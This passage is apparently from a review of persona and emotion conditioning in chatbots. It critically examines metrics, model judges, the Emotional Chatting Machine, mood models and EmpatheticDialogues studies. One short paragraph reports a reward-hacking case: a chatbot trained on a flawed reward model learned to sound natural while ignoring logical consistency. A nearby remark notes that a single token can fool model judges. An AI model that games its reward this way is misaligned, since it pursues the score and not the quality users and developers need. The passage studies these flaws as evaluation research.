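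The simplest safeguard is to report support and contradiction separately. Welleck and colleagues did this, as did *Generating Persona Consistent Dialogues by Exploiting Natural Language Inference* (2019), which used NLI labels as a training reward and found more entailment and fewer contradictions. Saggar and colleagues' human rating scale also puts empty replies in the middle rather than at the top. The detector in *I like fish, especially dolphins* (2020) has only two labels, contradiction and non-contradiction. These are enough for filtering replies, but a score based on them doesn't distinguish a supporting reply from an empty one.

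More support isn't always better, either. Lee and colleagues define C as a sum over profile lines, but their figures appear to be averages per line, in percent. On that reading, the human replies in ConvAI2's training data score about 12, below ordinary BART at 15 and MoCoRP at 16. Both models' replies would then already draw on the profiles more than the human replies do, even though the people had been told to act theirs out.

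Asking about the persona directly can also expose evasion. *PersonaGym* (Samuel, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tested ten models on 200 personas with 10,000 questions. GPT-4o wrote the questions to suit each character. A model playing a cowboy might be asked for its favorite mode of transportation, and it scores low if it replies that it has no personal preferences. Claude 3 Haiku, which often resisted taking on a persona, averaged 3.47 out of 5 for persona consistency, while the other nine models scored between 4.12 and 4.81. The test still covers only how a character presents itself. *Beyond Recall* (2026) points out that a model can keep up a persona's voice without predicting what that person would decide in a new situation.

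### How far to trust a model judge

Lee and colleagues replaced human raters with G-Eval, a 2023 tool that has a language model grade text against written criteria. GPT-4o graded each of 100 ConvAI2 replies 20 times, using the profile and the conversation as context. For groundedness, 0 meant no mention of the persona and 1 meant effective use of it. GPT-4o scored coherence, engagingness and naturalness from 1 to 3.

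MoCoRP scored 0.49 for groundedness, ordinary BART 0.47 and the human replies 0.46. Grading each reply 20 times reduces the randomness in the judge's scores, but there are still only 100 replies. If each reply were scored only as grounded or not grounded, every average would have a standard error of about 0.05, so these differences could easily be chance. MoCoRP's lead over BART in engagingness is larger (1.85 against 1.74), but Lee and colleagues report no margin of error for it.

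Samuel and colleagues gave their judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, more guidance by adding to each question a description of every score from 1 to 5 and a sample reply that would earn it. They averaged the two judges' scores. For persona consistency, the correlation with human ratings was 0.85 for replies by Llama 2 13B, 0.62 for GPT-3.5 and 0.40 for Llama 2 70B. The last two models averaged about 4.7 out of 5, which left little variation for the judges to rank.

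Results from 2026 are often higher, but they depend on what the judge has to distinguish:

- In *PERSONA* (2026), model judges rated how strongly a reply expressed a personality trait. Their scores correlated at 0.91 on average with those of three experts.
- *From Facts to Insights* (2026) reports correlations of 0.82 and 0.84 between GPT-5.1 and two human annotators of role-play. The annotators correlated at 0.88 with each other, so the judge came close to human agreement.
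- *Persona-Pruner* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.87 between 50 people and two model judges, but they were ranking the outputs of only five models.
- For imitations of social media influencers, *From Memory to Behavior* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.56.
- In *NARRA-Gym for Evaluating Interactive Narrative Agents* (2026), people and model judges agreed on the best storytelling models but ranked those in the middle differently.

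These results fit Jiang and colleagues' finding that judges match people less well when answers are similar in quality. Ding, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *RoleRMBench & RoleRM*, tested this harder case with pairs of replies for the same character and conversation. On role consistency, GPT-4o agreed with people's choice in 66.9% of pairs and GPT-5 in 66.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. An 8-billion-parameter model that Ding and colleagues trained on people's rankings of role-play replies reached 80.3%. Both OpenAI models are now more than a year old, so current judges may do better.

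*PersonaEval* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether judges can recognize a character. A judge reads two turns of dialogue from a novel, a script or an educational video, is told who speaks first, and has to choose the second speaker from four or five described candidates. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 68.8% of the time, while 20 human volunteers averaged 90.8% on a sample of the questions.

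In one case, Harry Potter wonders why Ron doesn't understand him, and the other speaker calls him "Harry" and tells him he is getting obsessed with Malfoy. A later version of Gemini gave a 75% probability that this speaker was Hermione and 10% that it was Ron, the correct answer, because the measured tone seemed more like Hermione. This error is troubling in a judge of personas because it puts style ahead of evidence about who is talking to whom.

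The 68.8% probably understates how well judges do on ordinary material. Zhou and colleagues started with more than 110,000 dialogues and removed those where another model, Qwen-max, gave the right answer a probability above 50%. The volunteers' questions were also ones that DeepSeek-R1 had answered wrongly with high confidence, so they were hard for models but not necessarily for people. A judge of persona consistency is also normally told which character it is grading. Still, models trained to play roles did worse on the test than the general models they came from, so skill at playing a persona doesn't seem to carry over to judging one.

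Judges also have biases that averaging won't remove. Zhou and colleagues cite evidence that judges favor text from their own model family and that a single token can fool them. Samuel and colleagues kept the judges separate from the models under test. *PsyAgent* (2026) reran PersonaGym with one outside judge and reversed the order of the grading criteria as a check, but acknowledges that this doesn't eliminate the judge's bias.

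These errors matter more when the judge's scores are used to train a chatbot, because the chatbot learns to exploit the errors. *Echo-N1* (2025) describes a reward model that scored how human a reply sounded without seeing the conversation. The reward model did reasonably well when tested alone, but a chatbot trained on its scores learned to sound natural while ignoring logical consistency.

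## Giving the chatbot an emotion or a mood to express

A reply can be consistent with a character's profile and still have the wrong tone, because a profile rarely specifies how the character feels about a particular message. An emotion label, such as happy or angry, specifies this for a single reply. In *Emotional Chatting Machine*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2017) built a chatbot (ECM) that takes such a label as input.

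In one example from the ECM paper, a user says they are having their worst day ever because traffic made them late. A network given no emotion label replies "You were late." Given the label sad, ECM replies "It's depressing", and given angry, "The traffic is too bad!" The label happy produces "Keep smiling! Things will get better", disgust produces "Sometimes life just sucks", and like produces "I am always here to support you."

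Zhou and colleagues let the developer choose the emotion label, because the right emotion depends on who is replying. A friend may respond to a sad story with sympathy, an irritable stranger with anger, and an enemy with delight.

### Three ways to put an emotion into a sentence

ECM uses gated recurrent units (GRUs), a simpler relative of the LSTM. Its first mechanism, the emotion embedding, is a learned vector for each of six categories: angry, disgust, happy, like, sad and other. At each word, the decoder computes its new state as

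sₜ = GRU(sₜ₋₁, cₜ, yₜ₋₁, vₑ),

where cₜ is a summary of the user's message, yₜ₋₁ is the vector for the previous word and vₑ is the emotion vector. This is how Li and colleagues used speaker vectors in 2016, with an emotion in place of a user.

A fixed vector pushes equally hard at every word, which can damage the grammar. The second mechanism, the internal memory, therefore starts each reply with a list of numbers M for the chosen emotion and uses it up as the sentence proceeds:

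amount read = read gate × Mₜ

Mₜ₊₁ = write gate × Mₜ.

The decoder receives the amount read as an additional input. The read and write gates take values between 0 and 1, so the memory can only shrink. If the write gate were 0.7 at every step, about 3% of the memory would remain after ten words. Training also penalizes any memory left at the end of the reply, because the sentence is meant to have fully expressed the emotion by then. The next reply starts with a full memory, so this decay does not give the chatbot a lasting mood.

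The third mechanism, the external memory, separates emotional words such as "lovely" from ordinary words such as "person". At each step the network computes a number α between 0 and 1 and sets

P(ordinary word w) = (1 − α) × P₁(w)

P(emotional word w) = α × P₂(w),

where P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities within each vocabulary. If α is 0.3 and "lovely" has a probability of 0.2 among emotional words, its final probability is 0.06.

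Training adds a penalty of −log α wherever the human reply has an emotional word, where α is the probability the network gives to using one. The ordinary penalty already includes −log α at those positions, so training counts it twice. If 10% of the words people use in some context are emotional, ordinary training would bring α to 0.10, but with the double penalty the best value is 0.2/1.1, or about 0.18. ECM therefore learns to use emotional words more often than people do, which should make the emotion more obvious and the predictions worse. Consistent with this, when Zhou and colleagues removed the external memory, perplexity fell from 65.9 to 61.8, the lowest of any version, and the emotion came through less often.

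### Better emotion, and a failure on anger

The training data consisted of about 4.4 million replies to 218,000 posts on Weibo, a Chinese social network. The replies had no emotion labels, so Zhou and colleagues trained a classifier on part of a collection of about 23,000 hand-labelled sentences and used it to label the replies. The classifier was right on 62.3% of held-out sentences.

For the human evaluation, three raters read replies to 200 posts, with one reply per post for each of the six labels. They scored each reply's content from 0 to 2, based on whether it was natural and suited the post, and gave 1 point for emotion if the reply expressed the requested emotion.

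| Model | Perplexity | Emotion accuracy (classifier) | Content (0–2) | Emotion (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No emotion label | 68.0 | 0.179 | 1.255 | 0.152 |
| Emotion embedding only | 62.5 | 0.724 | 1.256 | 0.363 |
| Full ECM | 65.9 | 0.773 | 1.299 | 0.424 |

The raters' emotion scores rose a great deal, but their content scores hardly changed. In side-by-side comparisons, they preferred ECM to the baseline 61.4% of the time and to the embedding-only model 56.9% of the time. The baseline was at a disadvantage because it can't vary its reply by emotion. Zhou and colleagues used its six most probable replies to each post, so they compared its second to sixth choices with ECM's first choice for each label.

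The averages also hide large differences between emotions.

| Requested emotion | Training replies | Content, baseline → ECM | Emotion, baseline → ECM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1,226,954 | 1.308 → 1.460 | 0.337 → 0.697 |
| Disgust | 689,295 | 1.285 → 1.233 | 0.038 → 0.193 |
| Sad | 537,028 | 1.270 → 1.352 | 0.077 → 0.313 |
| Happy | 306,364 | 1.223 → 1.428 | 0.257 → 0.700 |
| Angry | 234,635 | 1.223 → 0.98 | 0.052 → 0.217 |

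With the angry label, the content score fell from 1.223 to 0.98, and only about a fifth of the replies sounded angry to the raters. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of training data for anger and disgust, but disgust had more than twice as many examples as happy, which did very well. A more likely cause is that few posts call for an angry or disgusted reply, while the test required one for every post. For a post by someone who had laughed until they cried, the angry version of ECM produced "What do you mean? I don't understand." Zhou and colleagues also say that such rare pairings of emotions gave poor replies. Classifier errors may have made the results worse.

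### The classifier on both sides of the test

Emotion accuracy is the share of generated replies that a classifier assigns to the requested emotion. Zhou and colleagues appear to have used the same classifier that labelled the training data. If so, the measure is circular, because ECM was trained to produce sentences that this classifier labels with the requested emotion, including those it labels wrongly. That would explain how ECM could score 77.3% when the classifier labelled only 62.3% of human sentences correctly.

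Raters found the requested emotion in 42.4% of ECM's replies, averaged over the five named emotions and leaving out "other". The classifier must have accepted at least about 73% of the replies for those five emotions, assuming equal numbers for each label. This minimum applies if it accepted every reply in the "other" category. Part of the gap may come from the training data, where 73.7% of the replies labelled as emotional contain only common words that express an emotion vaguely if at all. A classifier can learn to sort such sentences by cues that a reader doesn't notice.

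The perplexity test has another problem. ECM needs an emotion label for every recorded reply in the test set, and Zhou and colleagues don't say which labels they used. The only reply labels they describe are those the classifier produced from the replies themselves, so the emotional models were very probably given information computed from the reply they had to predict.

Such a hint could account for the whole gain. Because the label is computed from the reply, the information it adds equals the uncertainty about the label once the message is known. This is at most 2.3 bits per reply, given how often each label occurs in the training data. The embedding lowered perplexity from 68.0 to 62.5, which saves 0.12 bits per token. Over a ten-token reply, that is 1.2 bits, less than the label alone could provide.

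The fall in perplexity is therefore not evidence that ECM would predict people's replies better in use, although the labels still let a developer control the tone of its replies.

### When the program has to choose the emotion

Wei, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Emotion-aware Chat Machine*, tested ECM without having a developer pick the emotion label. They relabelled the Weibo data with a classifier that was 72.6% accurate. For each test post, a program detected the emotion, an error-prone step, and instructed ECM to express the emotion that most often follows it in the data. Three graduate students judged the replies to 200 posts.

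| Model | Suits the post | No clash of emotion | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No emotion label | 0.390 | 0.815 | 0.360 |
| Emotion embedding only | 0.280 | 0.795 | 0.250 |
| ECM | 0.355 | 0.870 | 0.310 |
| Wei and colleagues' model | 0.415 | 0.885 | 0.390 |

ECM's replies clashed with the post's emotion less often than the plain network's, but fewer of them made sense. Its overall deficit of 10 replies in 200 could be due to chance. The embedding-only model's deficit of 22 is harder to attribute to chance, although the same method had not made the content of replies worse in the original study.

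Wei and colleagues' own model reads the post's meaning and emotional words together, computes a mixture of emotions rather than a single label, and feeds this mixture to the decoder. They report statistically significant improvements over all the other models, but the overall lead over the plain network is only six replies in 200. There is little reason to expect a large gain, because an emotion computed from the post alone adds no new information.

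*Target Guided Emotion Aware Chat Machine* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes a later version that learns from the true reply without leaking it into the test. During training, one network estimates the emotion of the true reply, while another learns to make a similar estimate from the post alone. Only the second runs in the test. BLEU on single words rose from 0.231 to 0.271, but the share of replies that people accepted on both counts stayed at 0.390. The paper also shows that a forced emotion can fit badly. When asked for an angry reply to a post about the surprising effect of some coffee, ECM produced "What book is it?!?"

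### Emotions as positions on three scales

Labels like angry and afraid have no order or distance between them, so a program can't use them to represent a gradual change of mood. Psychologists also describe emotions with three numbers: valence (how pleasant the emotion is), arousal (how much energy it involves) and dominance (how much in control the person feels). *Evaluating Human-LLM Representation Alignment* (2025) gives the example of someone whose banana plant is turning brown, which has very low valence, low arousal and low dominance.

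Wen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Personality-affected Emotion Generation in Dialog Systems*, use these published values, listed here from the highest arousal to the lowest:

| Emotion | Valence | Arousal | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | −0.62 | 0.82 | −0.43 |
| Surprise | 0.40 | 0.67 | −0.13 |
| Anger | −0.51 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Joy | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Disgust | −0.60 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
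| Neutral | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sadness | −0.63 | −0.27 | −0.33 |

Anger and fear are both unpleasant and energetic, and they differ most in dominance. Sadness is the only emotion on the list with negative arousal.

### Personality as a weight on changes of mood

Wen and colleagues wanted a chatbot's emotions to follow from its personality. To predict which emotion a character will express next, their program first estimates how the character's mood changes, then chooses one of seven emotions based on the new mood, the personality and the conversation.

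They place moods at the corners of the valence and arousal scales. Joy and surprise belong to the mood (1, 1, 0), anger, disgust and fear to (−1, 1, 0), and sadness to (−1, −1, 0). The mood changes by

V′ = V + P_V × d_V

A′ = A + P_A × d_A

D′ = D + P_D × d_D.

V, A and D are the old values. A network computes the changes d from the conversation, and a softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1. The weights P come from the "big five" personality traits. For valence, the starting weight is

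P_V = 0.21 × extraversion + 0.59 × agreeableness + 0.19 × neuroticism.

These coefficients come from a psychological study of 72 people, and training adjusts the resulting weights.

Rachel from *Friends* scores 0.521, 0.552 and 0.469 on these three traits, which gives her a starting weight of 0.52 for valence. If she is sad, her valence is −1, and if the conversation gives d_V a value of 0.6, her new valence is −1 + 0.52 × 0.6 = −0.69. Phoebe's weight is 0.44, so the same d_V would raise her valence from −1 to only −0.73.

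Training has to change these weights considerably. Since d_V can't exceed 1, a weight of 0.52 could never raise Rachel's valence above −0.48. Yet in one test case she goes from sadness to joy in a single exchange, after a man tells her that she'll be fine and just hasn't had closure. The trained program correctly predicted joy. The softmax also keeps d_V from being negative, so any one character's valence can only rise or only fall, depending on the sign of the weight, and the second step has to correct the result. *Automatically Select Emotion for Response via Personality-affected Emotion Transition* (Wen, Cao and colleagues, 2021) described an earlier version that had no softmax and allowed changes in both directions.

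### Predicting emotions in *Friends*

The data consists of 6,527 short excerpts from *Friends* scripts. Each has a line by one of the six main characters, a line by somebody else, and the first character's reply. Earlier researchers had labelled the emotion of every line. They had also rated the characters' personalities in 711 dialogues, and Wen and colleagues averaged these ratings for each character.

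They measured success with F-scores. The F-score for each emotion combines the share of predictions of that emotion that were right with the share of its actual cases that the program found. The macro average counts all seven emotions equally, while the weighted average counts common emotions more. All the programs in the table build on BERT, a pretrained transformer that reads text. The first row is calculated from the frequency of neutral replies, which is about 43%.

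| Program | Macro F-score | Weighted F-score |
|---|---|---|
| Always predicts neutral | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Text only | 0.242 | 0.375 |
| Text and personality | 0.254 | 0.349 |
| Text and mood change | 0.247 | 0.368 |
| Text, mood change and personality | 0.269 | 0.392 |

The full program was the best on both averages over ten runs, but it still predicted emotions poorly. It beat the text-only program by 0.017 on the weighted average and 0.027 on the macro average. Much of the macro gain came from disgust, a rare emotion that the text-only program almost never got right. Adding the personality weights to the mood-change program did not raise the macro average significantly. On almost the same excerpts, the 2021 version did worse on the macro average (0.203) and better on the weighted average (0.424).

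The experiment also can't separate the effect of personality from the effect of identity. The same six characters appear in the training and test data, and each has a unique set of trait scores, so the program could be using the scores only to recognize a character, such as Rachel. Replacing the scores with six arbitrary codes, or testing the program on characters it had never seen, would have distinguished the two effects.

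The program derives the mood from the emotion label of the character's previous line and uses it for only one reply, so it doesn't last as a mood normally would. The program also doesn't write replies, so the F-scores don't measure whether a chatbot that followed its predictions would be better to talk to.

### Carrying a mood through a conversation

A large language model can act out a mood described in its prompt, but the mood may not last through the conversation. *Don't Get Too Excited* (2025) gave pairs of language models prompts with opposite levels of valence and arousal. Several of the models drifted towards a shared level, especially of valence, and with Gemma 2 the two sides had converged by the eighth round. Some researchers therefore store the mood outside the model, update it after each turn and write the current value into the prompt.

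Subaharan (2026), in *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics*, gave the stored mood inertia. If a is the mood, u its speed of change and â the sentiment of the latest exchange, then

new u = μu + (1 − μ)(â − a)

new a = a + new u.

A higher μ gives the mood more inertia. If the mood starts at zero and μ is 0.8, two hostile exchanges with a valence of −1 lower it to −0.52, and a friendly exchange with a valence of 1 then raises it slightly, to −0.47. If μ is 0.95, the hostile exchanges lower the mood only to −0.15, but it keeps falling after the friendly one, to −0.18.

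Subaharan ran a fixed 25-turn conversation, hostile from turn 6 and friendly from turn 14, with a 7-billion-parameter model. The mood became positive again in all five runs with μ at 0.8 and in none with μ at 0.95. It also recovered in all five runs with μ at 0, where the formula reduces to a = â and the stored mood is just the latest sentiment score, with no memory of earlier turns. The benefit there came from putting the score into the prompt. The control without a stored mood counts as never recovering, although its valence stayed near zero throughout. All these results describe a mood value that a word-list program computed from the text, and nobody rated the replies.

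Croissant, Frister and colleagues (2024) did have people judge the conversations in *An appraisal-based chain-of-emotion architecture for affective language model game agents*. After each message from the player, the model generates and stores the video game character's emotional reaction to the situation, then writes the reply with all the stored emotions as input. They compared this design with two others in a randomized study and report better results on a range of user-experience measures. The design adds both a step of reasoning about the situation before every reply and a record of past emotions, so the improvement may not come from the record.

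The most direct evidence that a lasting mood improves conversation comes from *Sentipolis* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which simulates 12 hours in a small town of 25 characters, each played by a language model. Every character has stored values for valence, arousal and dominance, which change during conversations and when the character reflects on events, and otherwise fade with a half-life of two hours. The program translates these values into a description of the emotion for the prompt, and stores memories with the emotions they caused. A character who argued with a neighbour in the morning can therefore still be irritable when they next meet.

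Three language models from different companies graded the conversations, and their grades agreed well with those of human annotators. Scores for emotional continuity were roughly double those of characters with no emotion system. This mostly confirms that the models followed their prompts, since the prompt described the emotion that was supposed to continue. Scores for communication, which covers clarity and responsiveness, rose by about 30% on average. This gain is more informative because no part of the system was designed to improve communication directly.

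The baseline characters lacked both a description of their emotions and a mood that carried over, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the carryover. Fu and colleagues also removed components one at a time and report that the mood's gradual fading mainly helped believability and communication. This suggests that how the mood changes over time matters, as well as its presence in the prompt.

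The gains depended on the model. Believability rose with GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 but could fall with the smaller GPT-4o mini. Empathy rose by 28% with GPT-5.2 and by 22% with GPT-4o mini, but fell by 6% with Grok 4. Fu and colleagues suspect that Grok 4 gave too much weight to its own character's emotional state and too little to the other person's.

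## Responding to the user's emotion in EmpatheticDialogues

When a user announces a promotion, a chatbot has to recognize how that person feels, whatever mood its own character is in. Rashkin, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Empathetic Open-domain Conversation Models*, introduced EmpatheticDialogues, a set of 24,850 conversations for training and testing this skill. They also tested whether giving the chatbot a label for the user's emotion helps.

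### Conversations about a feeling

Rashkin and colleagues hired 810 workers on Mechanical Turk. Each worker chose an emotion word, such as "proud" or "afraid", and described in one to three sentences a time when they had felt that way. The workers then chatted in pairs, with the speaker talking about the situation they had described and the listener responding. The chats averaged 4.3 messages. In one, the speaker mentions strange noises around the house at night, and the listener replies, "oh no! That's scary! What do you think it is?"

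EmpatheticDialogues uses 32 emotions. The software offered workers the emotions with the fewest conversations so far, so the collection is fairly balanced, ranging from 5.1% of conversations for "surprised" to 1.9% for "faithful". In DailyDialog, by contrast, only about 5% of messages have a label other than "none" or "happy".

The listener saw neither the emotion word nor the written description, and had to infer the feeling from what the speaker said. The models take the listener's role, so Rashkin and colleagues withheld the same information from them. A chatbot in ordinary use doesn't receive a label either. This makes the test fairer than the one for the Emotional Chatting Machine, whose labels very probably came from the replies it had to predict.

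### Training on empathetic conversations

The experiments used three transformers, all trained first on Reddit conversations. One generates replies. The other two, a small model and a larger one built on BERT, pick a reply from a pool of existing messages. Crowdworkers rated from 1 to 5 how well each reply showed understanding of the speaker's feelings, giving at least 100 ratings per model.

Further training on EmpatheticDialogues raised the generative model's empathy rating from 2.31 to 3.25. Its perplexity fell from 27.96 to 21.24, equivalent to 0.40 fewer bits per token.

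The small retrieval model's rating rose from 2.82 to 3.76, but two thirds of that gain needed no further training. The original model scored 3.45 when it chose from replies in EmpatheticDialogues instead of Reddit comments. The further-trained model scored only 2.51 when it chose from Reddit comments. Much of what the raters liked was therefore in the replies that the human listeners had written.

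### Adding a predicted emotion

For the second experiment, Rashkin and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict the emotion word from the speakers' written descriptions. They ran it on each conversation and put its top prediction in front of the text, so that "I finally got promoted!" became "proud I finally got promoted!" For the retrieval models, they also labelled the candidate replies this way. They then trained the dialogue models on the labelled text.

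For comparison, they repeated the procedure with a classifier that sorts online newsgroup posts by topic, a task that has little to do with feelings. The table gives the average empathy ratings, with standard errors in parentheses. The human listeners' replies scored 4.19 (0.10).

| Model | Before training on EmpatheticDialogues | After training | With emotion label | With topic label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
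| Generative | 2.31 (0.12) | 3.25 (0.12) | 3.16 (0.12) | 3.09 (0.13) |
| Small retrieval | 2.82 (0.12) | 3.76 (0.11) | 3.44 (0.11) | 3.72 (0.12) |
| BERT retrieval | 3.06 (0.13) | 3.71 (0.12) | 3.93 (0.12) | 4.03 (0.10) |

Training improves every model by at least 3.7 standard errors, well beyond chance. The effects of the labels are much less certain. The emotion label's effect on the generative model is about half a standard error. The same label hurts the small retrieval model by 2.1 standard errors and helps the BERT model by 1.3. The topic label helps the BERT model by 2.0 standard errors, and the two labelled BERT models differ by only 0.6.

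Rashkin and colleagues also tried adding the classifier's top three or top five predictions, which changed the ranking. With five labels, the BERT model scored 4.08 with emotions and 3.72 with topics. Averaged over the three models and three numbers of labels, the ratings were 3.52 with emotion labels, 3.54 with topic labels and 3.57 with no labels. These differences are smaller than their standard errors, so the experiment provides no evidence that emotion labels in particular helped.

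Rashkin and colleagues suggest that labels may help larger models but not smaller ones, and say that this needs more experiments. On average, the BERT model scored higher with labels and the small retrieval model scored lower. This happened with both emotion labels and topic labels, so a better grasp of feelings is an unlikely explanation.

The automatic measures also show no clear benefit from the labels. The emotion label worsened the generative model's perplexity from 21.24 to 24.30, and the topic label worsened it to 25.40. These losses of 0.19 and 0.26 bits per token cancel about half or more of the improvement from training on the conversations. The retrieval models picked the true reply out of 100 candidates almost exactly as often with labels as without.

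With topic labels, the BERT model scored 4.03, only 1.1 standard errors below the human listeners, but its replies were clearly less relevant to the conversation (3.98 against 4.55). The model retrieves replies from other conversations, so the details may not fit the user's situation. When a parent wrote that their son had failed his exams, one version of the model retrieved a reply that expressed sympathy but addressed the parent as the student, hoping "you could pull your grade up!"

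### What a predicted label can still do

The predicted emotion is computed from the message, so it adds no information about the reply beyond what the message contains, but it could still help in practice. The classifier was trained on the speakers' emotion words, which were never given to the dialogue models, so its label could pass on some of what it learned. A label can also make a pattern easier to learn. If "proud" appears in front of many different messages, a network can learn to connect that word with congratulations, instead of learning separately how people respond to promotions, diplomas and trained puppies.

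The small retrieval model did worse with emotion labels, even though either benefit should be largest for a weak network. One reason may be that the classifier picked the right emotion only 43% of the time, although with 32 choices, some of its errors must have been mild, such as "terrified" for "afraid".

An emotion label should help more when it adds information the text lacks. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested this in *RE-LLM* with recorded speech. They gave a language model a transcript, either alone or with the speaker's true emotion, and a classifier scored the replies from 0 to 2 for emotional reaction. In one of their three collections, speakers read the same sentences in several emotions, so the transcript can't reveal which emotion the speaker was expressing. The label raised the score from 1.61 to 1.73 in that collection, but by only 0.04 in the other two, where the words reveal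 more about the emotion.

The label also affected how well the model asked about the speaker's experience. On the repeated sentences, this score rose from about 0.50 to 1.14, calculated from the percentages that Chen and colleagues report. A classifier assigned the scores, and people might have noticed a smaller difference, but we would expect this pattern if the label's value depends on what the text leaves out.

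### EmpRL and the level of empathy

Many researchers who used EmpatheticDialogues after 2018 built emotion recognition into the dialogue model. *Knowledge Bridging for Empathetic Dialogue Generation* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes KEMP, a model that learns to predict the speaker's emotion during training and infers it at test time. KEMP also looks up related concepts in a database of common knowledge, which links "birthday" to "happy", for example. Such links are absent from the message, but they are the same for every speaker, so a model can also learn them from enough text.

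*Empathy Level Alignment via Reinforcement Learning for Empathetic Response Generation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes EmpRL, a system that uses no emotion labels. The first stage of training is standard fine-tuning of T5, a general-purpose transformer with 220 million parameters, on EmpatheticDialogues. The second stage rewards replies for showing the same kind and degree of empathy as the human listener's reply.

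Three classifiers measure this, one for each way of expressing empathy in EPITOME, a framework from research on mental health support:

- **Emotional reaction** means expressing warmth or concern.
- **Interpretation** means showing an understanding of what the person is going through.
- **Exploration** means asking about it.

Each classifier labels a reply as having none, a weak form or a strong form. Ma and colleagues trained the classifiers on 3,084 posts and replies from mental health forums on Reddit. The reward is

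exp(−(L₁ + L₂ + L₃)),

where each L is the penalty for a mismatch between the generated reply and the human one. If the human reply's levels count as fixed, this is simply the product of the probabilities that the classifiers give to those levels in the generated reply. With probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9, for example, the reward is 0.36. A reply can therefore lose reward by showing more empathy than the human listener did. A further penalty keeps the model close to its first-stage version so that its sentences remain fluent.

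Ma and colleagues measured how often the classifiers found the same levels in the generated and human replies, a score they call Emp-F1. Three graduate students also rated replies to 100 conversations on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Model | Emp-F1 | Human rating of empathy |
|---|---|---|
| KEMP | 54.3 | – |
| CASE, which also uses common knowledge | 64.7 | 2.27 |
| T5, first stage only | 65.7 | – |
| Llama 3 8B, trained on EmpatheticDialogues | 67.7 | 3.20 |
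| EmpRL | 69.4 | 3.73 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), shown two examples | 64.8 | 4.19 |

The raters rated the general-purpose models much higher than CASE, which was designed for empathy. This suggests that broad training on text improved empathetic replies more than specialized emotion components did.

The rise in Emp-F1 from 65.7 to 69.4 is weak evidence that the reward helps, because the classifiers that computed the score also guided the training. ChatGPT had almost the same Emp-F1 as CASE but by far the highest human rating, so matching the human listener's level of empathy isn't the same as seeming empathetic. The students did not rate the first-stage T5, so their ratings don't show how much of EmpRL's 3.73 comes from the reward.

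In side-by-side comparisons, EmpRL beat Llama 3 in 42 conversations and lost in 35, with 23 ties. Ma and colleagues mark this lead as statistically significant, but it is only 0.8 standard errors from an even split. Against ChatGPT, EmpRL won 10 and lost 44. Ma and colleagues criticized ChatGPT for restating the user's emotion and then adding a comment in 47% of its replies.

### Explicit emotion recognition in large language models

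An emotion label may help a large language model even less. Bollepally and Yamauchi (2026), in *From Encoding to Generation*, examined the internal activity of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model as it replied to messages from EmpatheticDialogues. Without any label or special prompt, the model gave words related to emotion 1.89 times as much attention as the user's other words. Its representation of the message also resembled the target emotion more than its reply did. The weaker resemblance in the reply isn't necessarily a fault, since a good reply to a furious person need not be furious. These measurements don't show that the model uses the emotion to choose its reply.

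Asking such a model to name the emotion first can introduce errors. *Fluent but Unfeeling* (2025) compared models' guesses with the emotions people reported feeling, and found that no model was right more than 40% of the time without examples.

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) test a predicted emotion label most directly in *ER-EDF*. Their system predicts the user's emotion from speech and applies a rule for responding to it, such as calming an angry person, acknowledging a sad person's feelings or sharing a happy person's joy. They removed the parts one at a time from a version built on Audio Flamingo 3, a language model that accepts speech. The scores, multiplied by 100, measure how closely the emotional words in a reply match those in a reference reply.

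| Version | Acted conversations | Scenes from *Friends* |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt asking for an empathetic reply | −2.24 | 0.03 |
| Predicted emotion only | −2.25 | −0.05 |
| Rules only | 0.11 | 2.54 |
| Predicted emotion and rules | 1.22 | 3.12 |
| True emotion and rules | 0.70 | 3.14 |

The predicted emotion alone made no difference. The rules helped without it, and combining the two worked best. Replacing the predictions with the true labels hardly changed the scores, so recognition errors were not limiting the system. But a language model wrote the reference replies under instructions to offer support and validation, which favors rules that require the same things. Still, people preferred the full system to the plain prompt in about 80% of comparisons, averaged over five models.

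Jin, Ge and Tian (2026), in *EmoStance*, likewise argue that an emotion label doesn't determine how to respond, because two people with the same label may need different things, such as reassurance or a careful question. They had language models choose emoji for each message in EmpatheticDialogues, then trained a small network to predict from the conversation which attitude the next reply should take. The system passes this prediction to a 7-billion-parameter model as a vector rather than a word. In blind comparisons, 20 people preferred its replies in 62.2% of judgments, excluding ties.

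Other results are more favorable to explicit reasoning about emotion. *EmoLLM* (2026) describes a model that works through what an event means to the user before it replies, and removing that structure lowered its empathy scores on all four datasets. In *EmoMed* (2026), 34 of 44 people preferred a medical assistant's replies when its prompt took account of the user's emotion. However, the alternative was a neutral prompt, so the preference may come simply from asking for a caring tone rather than from using the user's emotion.

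### How people and model judges rate empathy

Rashkin and colleagues' crowdworkers answered a single question about understanding, which is hard to answer consistently. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, had communication experts, crowdworkers and language models rate 200 conversations using four sets of questions. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

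| Who is compared | EmpatheticDialogues empathy question | Median of all 21 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with one another | 0.51 to 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Experts and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Experts and crowdworkers | 0.15 | 0.33 |

On the EmpatheticDialogues question, crowdworkers and Gemini agreed no better than chance. Agreement was higher on questions about visible behavior, such as whether the reply gives advice or asks the person to say more. Crowdworkers rated more generously than experts on 18 of the 21 questions. The standard errors in the 2018 results account for random disagreement between raters, but not for a shared tendency to rate generously.

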